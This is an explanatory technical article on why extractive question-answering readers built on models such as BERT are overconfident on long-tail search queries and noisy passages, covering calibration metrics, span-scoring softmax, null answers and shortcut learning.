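# Overconfidence of machine reading models on long-tail queries and noisy search results

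## Answering questions from search results

Web question answering systems answer a search query directly, with a name, a date or a short phrase placed above the usual list of links. Most have two parts. A retriever selects passages from the web or another large collection. A reader, also called a machine reading comprehension (MRC) model, is trained to find answers in text and produces an answer from the question and one or more passages. The reader also gives a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the chance that the answer is right. A reader is overconfident when its confidence is higher, on average, than the share of its answers that are right. This matters in search because a system often has little besides the confidence to determine whether it should show an answer or only the links.

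*Retrieving and Reading*, a 2021 survey by Zhu, Lei and colleagues, traces automatic question answering to Baseball, a 1961 program that answered questions about American baseball games from a small store of facts. In 1999 the Text REtrieval Conference, a series of public evaluations of search technology, set the open version of the problem, which was to find the answer to any question in a large collection of news articles. Researchers soon turned to search engines as the source of text. The web held far more answers than any local collection, but systems also had to filter out a great deal of irrelevant material.

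### One query through the pipeline

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) introduced DrQA, a system that became a model for later work. Its retriever compares the words and word pairs in a question with those in more than five million Wikipedia articles, giving rare words more weight, and returns five articles. Its reader, a neural network, then scores the positions in each paragraph as possible starts and ends of an answer and returns the best span (a stretch of consecutive words). A reader that always copies its answer from a passage is called an extractive reader.

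Commercial search adds a few steps. *Controlling Risk of Web Question Answering* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes a component that first checks whether a query is likely to have a short answer. The retriever then ranks passages and, for speed, often passes only the top one to the reader. The reader returns either a span, which the search page displays as a direct answer, or a null answer, which indicates that the passage contains no answer.

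Their paper shows two direct answers from search engines. For the query "who invented the telegraph", the answer was "Samuel Morse", which they count as correct. For "who made listerine", the answer was wrong. The passage under it named the mouthwash's developer, Joseph Lawrence, so the error came from the reading step and not from retrieval.

DrQA's results suggest that a reader can fail often even when retrieval succeeds. Its reader gave exactly the expected answer to 69.5% of questions when given the right paragraph, 49.4% when given the right article, and 27.1% when the system had to search all of Wikipedia. In that last setting, the five retrieved articles contained the answer to 77.8% of questions, so the reader correctly answered only about a third of the questions it could have. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the drop in accuracy to the questions, which came from a dataset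 not designed for search.

### Closed datasets and real queries

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, was for years the standard test of machine reading. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia and cut them into 23,215 paragraphs. They paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph while looking at it, and to highlight the answers in the text. They asked the workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting in the interface. The workers produced 107,785 question-answer pairs, which the team split by article, with 80% for training and the rest for development and testing.

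SQuAD is a closed dataset, meaning a fixed collection of questions and passages whose test questions come from the same source as its training questions. A high score shows that a model can answer more questions of the same kind. In the original version, every question also came with a passage guaranteed to contain the answer.

When people write questions with the passage in view, the passage affects their wording. One SQuAD question, "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?", makes sense only to someone who already has the paragraph about the university. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, point to the unnaturally large overlap in wording between SQuAD's questions and their passages. On three sets of questions from people who did not know the answer, a learned retriever led to exact-match scores 6 to 19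 points higher than BM25, a standard formula for matching words. On SQuAD it did worse than BM25, as one would expect when the questions already contain many of the passage's words.

People who search do not have a passage in front of them, and often no good passage exists. In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues paired real Google queries with a Wikipedia page from the top five results. Annotators found a short answer, or a yes or no, for only 36% of the queries. Su and colleagues used some 300,000 pairs of query and passage from the Chinese search engine Sogou, and about 60% of the passages did not answer the query. High scores on SQuAD were therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle search. According to *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), several models had surpassed human performance on SQuAD as of January 2021, but the best models still lagged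 behind people on Natural Questions.

### What "long-tail" means

Search traffic has a few very common queries and an enormous number of rare ones, called the long tail. Google says 15% of each day's searches are new. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* (2025) reports the yearly total, which implies some 750 billion new searches a year. "New" here refers to the query as typed, but a query can be rare in other ways that pose different problems for a reading model.

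Rare wording is the mildest form of the long-tail problem. *Generic Intent Representation in Web Search* (2019) found that many tail queries are unusual ways of asking for something others have already asked for. Someone who types "guy who first cooked up listerine" wants the same fact as someone who types "who made listerine".

A query can also be long-tail because it asks about something rare. *RPDR* (2026) treats a question as long-tail when its subject appears less often than some threshold. *TailNLG* (2026) counts the recorded facts about each entity, and puts London among the common ones and the Turkish cartoonist Doğan Güzel in the tail. It also notes that the field has no generally accepted definition of the long tail. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls rarity necessary but insufficient, and sorts long-tail knowledge by whether it is sparse because of language,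 culture, specialist field or time.

Finally, a question may ask about a rare kind of relation, even when its subject is famous and it uses ordinary words. Training sets contain many questions about who wrote or founded something and few about less common relations. *Relation-Guided Pre-Training for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021) examined this imbalance in Natural Questions and found that it severely affects how well models generalise to rare relations.

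Even datasets of real queries cover the long tail unevenly. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept only queries of eight words or more that several users had issued within a short time, which excludes one-off queries.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is useful only if it corresponds to something. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual standard: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. A system is perfectly calibrated if this holds at every level of confidence *p*:

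$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No finite test can check every value of *p*, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

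Here *n* is the number of answers, *B<sub>m</sub>* is a bin, and acc and conf are its accuracy and average confidence. The vertical bars remove the sign of each gap, so, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out, an ECE above zero can reflect confidence that is too high, too low or a mixture. Evidence of overconfidence must also include a report that average confidence exceeds accuracy.

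### Coverage and risk

A system can use confidence to withhold doubtful answers. It fixes a threshold, shows the answers at or above it and abstains on the rest, a practice that researchers call selective prediction. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answers shown}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers shown}}{\text{answers shown}}$$

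In web search, Su and colleagues count an error only when the page displays a wrong answer. This includes any span shown for an unanswerable question, meaning one whose answer is not in the passage. They do not count mistaken null answers, where the model returns no answer although the passage contains one, because the user still has the ordinary links.

A higher threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk. To compare systems without settling on one threshold, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). With *n* answers in order of confidence, it is the average of the *n* risks that result from showing the top one, the top two and so on down to all of them:

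$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \text{risk}(\text{top } k)$$

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) describes the area under the risk-coverage curve as the foremost measure for systems that can abstain. A smaller area is better.

Suppose a reader answers ten questions and gets five right. The table lists its answers from most to least confident, with the coverage and risk when the threshold is set at each answer's confidence. The last column is for a second hypothetical reader that gives the same ten answers with different confidences.

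| Answer | Confidence, reader A | Coverage | Risk | Confidence, reader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.98 | 10% | 0% | 0.49 |
| Right | 0.94 | 20% | 0% | 0.47 |
| Wrong | 0.90 | 30% | 33% | 0.59 |
| Right | 0.86 | 40% | 25% | 0.45 |
| Right | 0.82 | 50% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Wrong | 0.78 | 60% | 33% | 0.57 |
| Wrong | 0.74 | 70% | 43% | 0.55 |
| Right | 0.70 | 80% | 38% | 0.41 |
| Wrong | 0.66 | 90% | 44% | 0.53 |
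| Wrong | 0.62 | 100% | 50% | 0.51 |

Reader A's average confidence is 0.80 and its accuracy is 0.50, so it is badly overconfident. With bins of width 0.2, the five answers above 0.8 have an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.10. The other five have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.20, a gap of 0.50. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.30. The confidences are still somewhat useful, because answering only when confidence is above 0.8 halves coverage but cuts risk from 50% to 20%. The AURC is 0.29, compared with 0.18 for the best possible ordering of these ten answers.

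Reader B's confidences all fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6. Their average and the reader's accuracy are both 0.50, so its ECE is zero. But it gives every wrong answer a higher confidence than any right one, and its AURC is 0.82. At a threshold of 0.5, users see five answers, all of them wrong.

Narrower bins would reveal reader B's miscalibration, but they would not reveal the problem with a reader that gave all ten answers a confidence of exactly 0.5. That reader would be perfectly calibrated on this set, yet its confidences would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, found a similar problem in a real system. They took a retriever and an extractive reader with an accuracy of 34.1% on Natural Questions and applied a standard correction, which divides the reader's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities.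 The ECE fell from 48.2 percentage points to 2.7. But a stricter measure, which averages two errors, how far confidence falls short of 1 on right answers and how far it exceeds 0 on wrong ones, barely changed, going from 44.2 to 44.4. In one of their tests on questions from another dataset, the correction moved all the confidences into the range from 0.1 to 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed together.

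*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) also shows that confidence can be perfectly calibrated over all questions but wrong within each group of similar ones. For example, a reading model might assign 0.7 confidence to every answer and be right on 90% of common queries and 50% of rare ones. If the two kinds are equally frequent, the model is perfectly calibrated overall. But it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on rare queries, and a user who asks one has no way of seeing that.

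### The claim of 2019

Su and colleagues traced wrong direct answers to two causes. The first is that reading models generalise poorly. A model that matches people on a closed dataset cannot handle many of the question and answer patterns in long-tail queries and noisy search results on the open web, because they were absent from its training. The second is that the model's probabilities stay high when its answer is wrong, so neither the system nor the user has any warning.

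Poor accuracy and overconfidence need separate evidence, because poor accuracy alone would be manageable. A reader that failed on half of all rare queries could abstain on those if its confidence was low whenever it failed. For evidence of overconfidence, the paper relied mainly on earlier research into neural networks in general, including that of Guo and colleagues, who had tested classifiers of images and documents rather than readers. Its own experiments introduced a method for withholding doubtful answers and measured how well confidence ranks answers, not how well it is calibrated. But they did show that, on the Sogou data, an ordinary reader's confidence peaked at the high end both for right answers and for answers to questions that the passage could not answer.

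The paper dealt with extractive readers. Many products have since replaced these with language models, which compose their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that these models are generally overconfident too, whether their answers are right or wrong.

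## How a reader turns a passage into an answer and a probability

An extractive reader calculates its answer and its confidence together. It scores the positions in a passage, converts the scores to probabilities and returns the span with the highest probability. The simplest measure of confidence is that probability, which researchers call MaxProb. Because the conversion compares a span only with the other candidates in the calculation, MaxProb depends heavily on what those candidates are.

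### Scoring the words

BERT, a neural network from Google, became a standard basis for extractive readers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues trained it in two stages, described in *BERT* (2018). They first hid 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia articles, and trained the network to predict the hidden tokens from the text on both sides. They then fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further on a particular task, such as the question-passage pairs of SQuAD.

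The reader joins the question and the passage into one sequence, with a special marker at the front and another between them. The network then computes a vector for each token, a list of 768 or 1,024 numbers depending on the model's size. Each vector depends on the whole sequence, so the vector for "Lawrence" in a passage about Listerine will differ between a question about who made Listerine and one about where it was made.

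Fine-tuning for SQuAD adds only two vectors to the network, a start vector *S* and an end vector *E*. If *T<sub>i</sub>* is the vector for token *i*, its start score is the dot product *S·T<sub>i</sub>* (multiply the matching entries and add up the results), and its end score is *E·T<sub>i</sub>*. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum:

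$$P_{\text{start}}(i) = \frac{e^{S\cdot T_i}}{\sum_k e^{S\cdot T_k}}, \qquad P_{\text{end}}(j) = \frac{e^{E\cdot T_j}}{\sum_k e^{E\cdot T_k}}$$

Exponentiating makes every value positive and turns differences between scores into ratios. A position that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable, and one that scores five points higher is about 148 times as probable.

The score of a span from *i* to *j* is the sum of its start and end scores, and the reader returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a probability for the span, which is itself a softmax over the span scores:

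$$P(i,j) = P_{\text{start}}(i)\,P_{\text{end}}(j) = \frac{e^{S\cdot T_i + E\cdot T_j}}{\sum_k\sum_l e^{S\cdot T_k + E\cdot T_l}}$$

This product is also the number that many developers see. Hugging Face, which distributes models and the software to run them, provides a ready-made question answering tool that reports it as the answer's score, according to a thread on its forum, *How to find confidence score in QA model in the pipeline module*.

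Multiplying the start and end probabilities treats the two positions as independent, which can distort the answer's probability. Suppose a passage names Morse and then Henry, and the reader gives each name half the start probability and half the end probability. Each name gets only 0.25. Another 0.25 goes to the whole stretch from "Morse" to "Henry", and the last 0.25 goes to a span that ends before it starts, which the reader can never return. Some later readers, such as *R2-D2* (2021), add a term that scores the start and end jointly.

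Training adjusts *S*, *E* and the rest of the network to reduce a loss, which is large when the correct positions have low probability. For an answer that starts at *a* and ends at *b*, the loss is

$$L = -\log P_{\text{start}}(a) - \log P_{\text{end}}(b)$$

The training loss reaches zero only if the model gives a probability of 1 to both the correct start and the correct end of the answer. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT this way for three passes through the SQuAD training data. They found that the two new vectors and this short training were enough to beat every system then on the SQuAD leaderboard.

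### Which span is best, and whether any is good

Softmax keeps only the differences between scores. If *z<sub>k</sub>* is the score of span *k*, adding the same constant *c* to every score in a passage changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_m e^{z_m + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_k}}{e^c \sum_m e^{z_m}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

A passage full of poor candidates can therefore yield the same probabilities as a passage full of good ones. Suppose a retriever returns one relevant and one irrelevant passage, each with three candidate spans. The relevant passage has a good answer and another span that is nearly as good. The irrelevant passage has no good answer, but one span is much better than the other two, perhaps because the question asks "who" and that span is the only name in the passage.

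| Passage | Span score *z* | *e<sup>z</sup>* | Probability within the passage | Probability over both passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 6 | 403.4 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| Relevant | 5 | 148.4 | 0.259 | 0.259 |
| Relevant | 3 | 20.1 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Irrelevant | -3 | 0.0498 | 0.987 | 0.0001 |
| Irrelevant | -8 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | less than 0.0001 |
| Irrelevant | -8 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | less than 0.0001 |

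With a separate softmax for each passage, the top span in the irrelevant passage gets 0.987 and the right answer gets 0.705, so a system that returned the more probable span would choose the wrong one. A single softmax over all six spans reverses the order, because the scores in the irrelevant passage are much smaller than those in the relevant one. But if the retriever returns only the irrelevant passage, its top span gets 0.987 again.

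The 0.987 is best understood as a conditional probability, the chance that this span is the answer if the passage contains one. Every passage in the original SQuAD contained an answer, so the distinction did not matter there, but passages returned by a search often contain none.

Training on one passage at a time does not set the overall level of the scores. The loss depends only on the probabilities, which stay the same when all the scores in a passage rise or fall by the same amount. Each training step pushes the correct position's score up by as much as it pushes the other scores down in total.

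The problem also affects systems that read only one passage for each query, which Su and colleagues describe as typical of web search. Such a system doesn't choose between passages, but if it applies one MaxProb threshold to all queries, it still compares probabilities from different passages. With a threshold of 0.8, it would withhold the right answer in the example and show the irrelevant one.

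### From paragraphs to documents

Researchers met this problem when they applied readers trained on single paragraphs to whole documents. They usually ran the reader on each paragraph and returned the highest-scoring span. DrQA, the 2017 system that searched Wikipedia, compared raw scores rather than probabilities. In the example above, that would give the right answer, since 6 is greater than -3. But the reader could have scored the irrelevant spans 6, 1 and 1, or 12, 7 and 7, with no change in its probabilities, and ordinary training does not favor one level of scores over another.

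Clark and Gardner (2018), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, found that raw scores were often a poor guide to which answer was correct. When asked how many tree species are in the rainforest, their paragraph reader gave the correct answer, "1,100", a lower score than "1,160,000", an area in square miles from another paragraph. For "Who was Warsz?", it scored the correct answer, "nobleman", below Maria Skłodowska-Curie, whom a paragraph described as one of the most famous people born in Warsaw.

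They suggested two causes: the level of the scores was arbitrary, and the reader had trained only on paragraphs that contained an answer, so it could rely on shortcuts that work only on such paragraphs. For example, picking the only number in a paragraph is a good strategy for a "how many" question if the paragraph contains the answer. If the paragraph doesn't contain the answer, the same strategy gives a high score to an unrelated number.

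Clark and Gardner tested four changes to training. All four added paragraphs without an answer, but they differed in how the loss accounted for those paragraphs. The reader used an older design than BERT. The last column below gives its F1 on standard SQuAD, where it is given the correct paragraph. Those scores come from an earlier version of the paper, Clark and Gardner (2017). F1 is like exact match but gives partial credit when the predicted answer shares words with the expected one.

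| Training method | How it works | F1 on single SQuAD paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Trains only on paragraphs that contain an answer | 80.78 |
| Shared normalisation | Applies one softmax to all the sampled paragraphs of a document | 80.23 |
| Merge | Joins the sampled paragraphs into one long text | 80.26 |
| No-answer option | Gives each paragraph an extra score for having no answer | 80.71 |
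| Sigmoid | Turns each position's score into a probability without reference to the others | 79.05 |

Under shared normalisation, the reader still processes each paragraph separately, without access to the rest. Only the denominator changes. The probability that an answer starts at token *a* of paragraph *p* becomes

$$P_{\text{start}}(a, p) = \frac{e^{s_{ap}}}{\sum_{j}\sum_{i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

where *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the start score of token *i* in paragraph *j*, and the sum covers all the sampled paragraphs. This gives the level of the scores an effect on the loss. If the irrelevant passage in the example had scores of 6, 1 and 1, the correct span's probability would fall from 0.705 to 0.411, and training would push the irrelevant scores down.

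A shared softmax keeps the order of the raw scores, so for a given set of scores, moving to one does not change which span comes first, and the gain has to come from training.

Clark and Gardner joined all the paragraphs of each SQuAD article into one document and had the reader process more and more of them, starting with those whose words best matched the question. The ordinary reader's F1 began to fall once it read more than two paragraphs. With shared normalisation, F1 rose to 72.37 at 15 paragraphs, and this was the only version that did not lose accuracy as the number grew. That is still below the score of about 80 on single paragraphs, partly because some questions make sense only alongside their own paragraph. Clark and Gardner judged this to be true of 10% of a sample of 500 questions.

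The fault was more severe on some datasets than on others. The researchers also used TriviaQA, a set of questions from trivia websites with documents from web searches. When each document was known to contain the answer, even the ordinary reader improved as it read more paragraphs. It began to lose accuracy when the documents were unfiltered, as they would be in search, and shared normalisation again did best. Clark and Gardner thought the fault was worst on SQuAD partly because its paragraphs are short, so the ordinary reader was trained on little irrelevant text.

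The merge and no-answer methods helped less. They also trained on paragraphs without answers, so the comparison suggests that making scores comparable helped beyond the effect of exposure to irrelevant text. Clark and Gardner said they aimed for well-calibrated confidence, but they measured how often the reader picked the right span. Their results show that shared normalisation improved the ranking of spans within a document, but not that its probabilities were calibrated.

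The shared-normalisation reader also had no way to leave a question unanswered, because its probabilities over a document's spans had to add up to 1 whether or not any span was an answer. Clark and Gardner examined 200 of its errors on TriviaQA and found that in 40.5% of them the document did not contain enough evidence to answer the question.

### The same fault in later readers

BERT was a much stronger reader, but it did not remove the problem. Wang, Ng and colleagues (*Multi-passage BERT*, 2019) trained one BERT reader with a separate softmax for each passage and another with a softmax shared across passages, then gave each increasing numbers of Wikipedia passages. The two started with the same F1 because they are equivalent with one passage. As passages were added, F1 fell significantly for the reader with separate softmaxes, while for the reader with the shared softmax it rose and levelled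 off after about ten passages.

Adding a separate model that scored each passage's relevance reduced but did not eliminate the first reader's losses. With those scores, the shared softmax raised exact match from 45.4% to 51.2% on SQuAD questions with all of Wikipedia to search. On Quasar-T, another set of trivia questions, the gain was smaller, from 49.7% to 51.3%. The first reader had also trained on passages without answers, so training on them was not enough by itself to make its scores comparable.

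Later systems combined the two kinds of softmax. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) kept a separate softmax for the spans of each passage and added another across passages to estimate how likely each was to be the right one to read. The system selects the most probable passage, then the best span in it. For each question, training used one passage with the answer and 23 without. *R2-D2* uses four scores, for the start, the end, the two jointly and the passage. It applies a softmax across all retrieved passages to each score and multiplies the results. Both designs help choose among passages, but neither tests whether any passage is good enough, because the passage probabilities also add up to 1.

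In *Probabilistic Assumptions Matter*, Cheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) found that a shared softmax can slightly lower a reader's score. They compared BERT readers that normalise within each paragraph and have a null answer with readers that normalise over the whole document and have none. When training on TriviaQA assumed that every paragraph containing the answer's text supported the answer, the paragraph readers did slightly better, with an F1 of 73.0 against 72.4. They suggest that the document readers had not learned to detect irrelevant paragraphs. When training assumed only that at least one mention in the document was right, the document reader reached 75.3. Training one model with both paragraph-level and document-level losses gave 75.9, which suggests that comparing passages and recognising irrelevant ones are partly separate skills.

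Haystack, a toolkit for building search and question answering systems, includes an extractive reader that scores each span independently. deepset's *Readers*, the reference page for version 2.25, describes this as a fix for a common issue in other implementations, where normalising each document's answers separately makes them harder to compare. Scoring spans independently resembles Clark and Gardner's sigmoid method, which would turn a score of -3 into 0.047 whatever else the passage contained. But Haystack's reader loads an already trained model, and changing how scores are converted to probabilities cannot make them comparable if the model's training did not.

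Haystack presents the result to developers as a probability from 0 to 1 and suggests setting a minimum, with 0.7 as an example. According to deepset's *ExtractiveReader*, the extractive reader component will move from the main package to a separate one in version 3.0.

### The null answer

With a null answer, the softmax can assign probability to something other than a span. In the example, suppose the irrelevant passage has a null answer with a score of 0. The sum in the denominator rises from 0.050 to 1.050, so the probability of the top span falls from 0.987 to 0.047, and the null answer gets 0.952. In the relevant passage, the same null answer lowers the top span's probability only from 0.705 to 0.704.

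The improvement depends on where the null score lies relative to the others. If the reader gave the null answer a score of -8, like the two weakest spans, the top span in the irrelevant passage would still get a probability of 0.980. If the null score were 0 but the irrelevant spans scored 6, 1 and 1, the top span would get 0.984. The null answer works only if the reader has been trained to score it above the spans when the passage contains no answer, and below the right span when it does.

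Levy, Seo and colleagues used an early version in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017). They appended a single number *b*, learned in training, to the list of start scores and to the list of end scores, as though the passage had one more position. Since *b* is the same for every question and passage, it acts as a fixed reference point, so adding a constant to the other scores now changes the probabilities. The model returns a span only if its score beats a learned threshold.

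Training a reader to give the null answer requires questions that the passage doesn't answer. Levy and colleagues made over two million by pairing a question about a person or thing with a sentence that stated a different fact about it. For example, they paired "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" with a sentence about her being a politician. Such pairs made up half of the training examples. In a sample of 40, only 14 had a wrong answer of the right type in the sentence, such as another person's name. The reader wrongly answered two of those 14 and one of the other 26. The sample is too small to establish a difference, but a reader could reject most of these questions by checking for the right type of word, so it matters which unanswerable questions go into training.

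In BERT, the null answer is a span that starts and ends at the marker at the front of the sequence. For an unanswerable question, training treats that position as the correct start and end, and the loss is otherwise the same. If *C* is the marker's vector, the score of the null answer is

$$s_{\text{null}} = S\cdot C + E\cdot C$$

This score varies with the question and the passage, unlike Levy and colleagues' fixed number. Raising all the scores by the same amount, including the marker's, again leaves the probabilities unchanged. The information is in the difference between the scores of the best span and the null answer. Clark and Gardner's no-answer option works similarly, using a small additional network to compute the null score.

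The reader could simply return whichever is more probable, the best span or the null answer. Devlin and colleagues instead required the span to win by a margin *τ*:

$$\max_{j \ge i}\,(S\cdot T_i + E\cdot T_j) > s_{\text{null}} + \tau$$

The reader returns the best span only if it is more than *e<sup>τ</sup>* times as likely as the null answer. They chose the value of *τ* that gave the highest F1 on a set of questions held back from training. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced a version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions in *Know What You Don't Know*, and tuned a threshold on the null probability in the same way. They found that this worked slightly better than returning the most probable option, and suggested that this might be because about a third of their training questions were unanswerable, compared with half of their test questions.

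A threshold tuned in this way suits the data it was tuned on, and web search differs from SQuAD in at least two ways. Unanswerable questions were more common in the Sogou data, and the relative harm of different errors is not the same. When the passage contains an answer, F1 gives a null answer no credit, the same as a wrong answer, whereas Su and colleagues' definition of risk does not count the null answer as an error. A search engine that adopted their definition would usually want a larger *τ* than the one that maximises F1, and so would return more null answers.

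Even a well-tuned null answer only helps prevent the reader from answering when the passage contains no answer. Su and colleagues treat this problem as separate from uncertainty about which answer is right. In the example, if the right answer in the relevant passage were the span with a score of 5, the null answer should still score low because the passage contains the answer, and the reader would return the wrong span with a probability of 0.704.

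## Why readers fail on questions unlike their training data

Training rewards a reader for giving the right span a high probability, regardless of how it finds the span. In a closed dataset, shortcuts such as picking the only number in a paragraph for a "how many" question often work. If one sentence repeats most of the question's words, the answer is probably in or near it. A reader trained on hundreds of questions about who sang a song can learn how passages usually state that fact, and a name that was the answer to many training questions is fairly likely to be right when it appears again. Test questions from the same source share these patterns, so accuracy stays high until the questions change.

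Earlier studies, cited in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022), found that matching answer types or words was enough to answer a substantial share of dataset questions. Readers that match human scores on some of these datasets do worse when the question is paraphrased, the answer is in an unfamiliar part of the passage, or the passage contains an added misleading sentence. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) cites other work in which models scored well on incomplete input, which suggests they didn't need to understand all of it.

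Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, built two synthetic datasets that label each question by whether a shortcut would answer it. Their readers learned the shortcut questions earlier than the challenging ones, and a high proportion of shortcut questions in training kept them from learning harder skills later. One possible reason is that a question adds almost nothing to the loss once a shortcut answers it with a probability near 1, so training on it does little to move the reader toward a better method.

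### Repeated questions

Some test questions also appear in the training data in different words, so a model does not even need a shortcut to answer them. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) looked for such repeats in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, a set of about 5,800 questions mined from a search engine. The creators of all three datasets had split their questions at random between training and testing, which leaves no exact duplicates but can put two versions of a question on opposite sides of the split.

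Lewis and colleagues used a computer to find repeated answers, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. To find repeated questions, they took 1,000 random test questions from each dataset and, for each one, showed three expert annotators up to 50 training questions with similar answers. The annotators marked those that asked the same thing and had the same answer. In a sample of 100 repeated pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

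The researchers then scored several systems separately on repeated questions, new questions with a familiar answer, and new questions with a new answer. Only one, the 2020 dense passage retrieval system (DPR), had an extractive reader. The last three columns show how often DPR's answer exactly matched the expected one.

| Dataset | Test answers also in training | Test questions also in training | DPR, repeated question | DPR, new question, familiar answer | DPR, new question, new answer |
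|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63.6% | 32.5% | 69.4% | 34.6% | 19.3% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 33.6% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| WebQuestions | 57.9% | 27.5% | 74.1% | 39.8% | 22.2% |

Lewis and colleagues found a mean gap of 63 percentage points between repeated and non-repeated data, but their comparison included systems that read no passages and depend much more on memory. For DPR, the gap between repeated questions and those with new answers was 49 to 52 points, depending on the dataset.

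Another system did no reading and simply returned the answer to the training question most similar to the test question. It scored 69.4% on the repeated questions in Natural Questions, the same as DPR, and did slightly better than DPR on those in the other two datasets. A high score on repeated questions is therefore not evidence that a system can read.

The size of DPR's gap is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from the retriever, because an extractive reader can use a remembered answer only if a retrieved passage contains it. Common answers, such as countries and public figures, also tend to appear in the training data. As Lewis and colleagues point out, this leaves fewer of them among the new answers, so questions with new answers may be harder for reasons other than novelty.

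### New combinations and new names

Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, asked what makes a new question difficult. They used software to break each question into parts: the question word, the verb, any entities with Wikipedia articles, and other details. "Who got the first Nobel Prize in Physics?" becomes "who", "got" and "first Nobel Prize in Physics". If *S<sub>q</sub>* is the set of parts in test question *q*, the question belongs to one of three groups:

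- **Overlap:** a single training question contains every part in *S<sub>q</sub>*.
- **New combination:** the training questions contain every part between them, but no single one contains them all.
- **New entity:** at least one of the entities appears in no training question.

Four annotators checked the results. "When is the next scandal episode coming out" counts as a new combination, because the training data has the same question about a different series and mentions *Scandal* elsewhere. These are the exact-match scores on Natural Questions:

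| System | Source of the answer | All questions | Overlap | New combination | New entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Copies a span from a passage | 41.3% | 71.3% | 25.9% | 33.8% |
| RAG | Composes an answer from passages | 44.5% | 75.8% | 30.4% | 37.7% |
| FiD | Composes an answer from passages | 53.1% | 78.9% | 40.0% | 47.7% |
| T5-11B | Composes an answer from memory | 36.6% | 81.5% | 17.5% | 12.6% |

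T5-11B, which answered without passages, did worse on new entities than on new combinations of familiar parts, while the systems with passages did worse on the new combinations. DPR showed the same order as those systems on TriviaQA, scoring 82.3% on overlapping questions, 46.1% on new combinations and 59.0% on new entities. On WebQuestions its scores were 73.5%, 31.1% and 31.3%, but many of the "new" entities there are well known and are missing from the training set only because it is so small.

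Both the retriever and the reader contributed to the drop. On Natural Questions, the top 20 passages contained the answer for 89.5% of overlapping questions, 74.7% of new combinations and 75.4% of questions with new entities. Dividing DPR's scores by these figures suggests that it succeeded roughly 80%, 35% and 45% of the time when the answer was available. Using the top 100 passages gives 78%, 31% and 41%. By this estimate, the retriever accounts for the smaller part of the drop. But Liu and colleagues found many passages that contained the right words without showing that they answered the question, so even a perfect reader would not have scored 100%.

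To isolate reading from retrieval, the analysis excluded questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Its main example was FiD, which generates its answers rather than extracting them from passages, so the results concern reading but not extraction. FiD did better on questions whose pattern was common in training, such as "who plays [entity] in [entity]". If it had handled every pattern equally well, its overall accuracy would have been about 11% higher. But the three groups of questions had a similar mix of common and rare patterns, so pattern frequency cannot explain why questions that overlapped with the training data were so much easier.

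Among new combinations, FiD did worse when the entity was common in the training questions. Many of these questions were about countries, for which a retriever can find many relevant passages containing plausible wrong answers. When asked how many farmers there are in the USA, FiD answered 2.2 million, which one passage gave as the number of farms. Another passage from the same article put the number of farmers at 3.2 million. Other questions in this group were ambiguous, such as one about a congressman's salary that did not specify a year.

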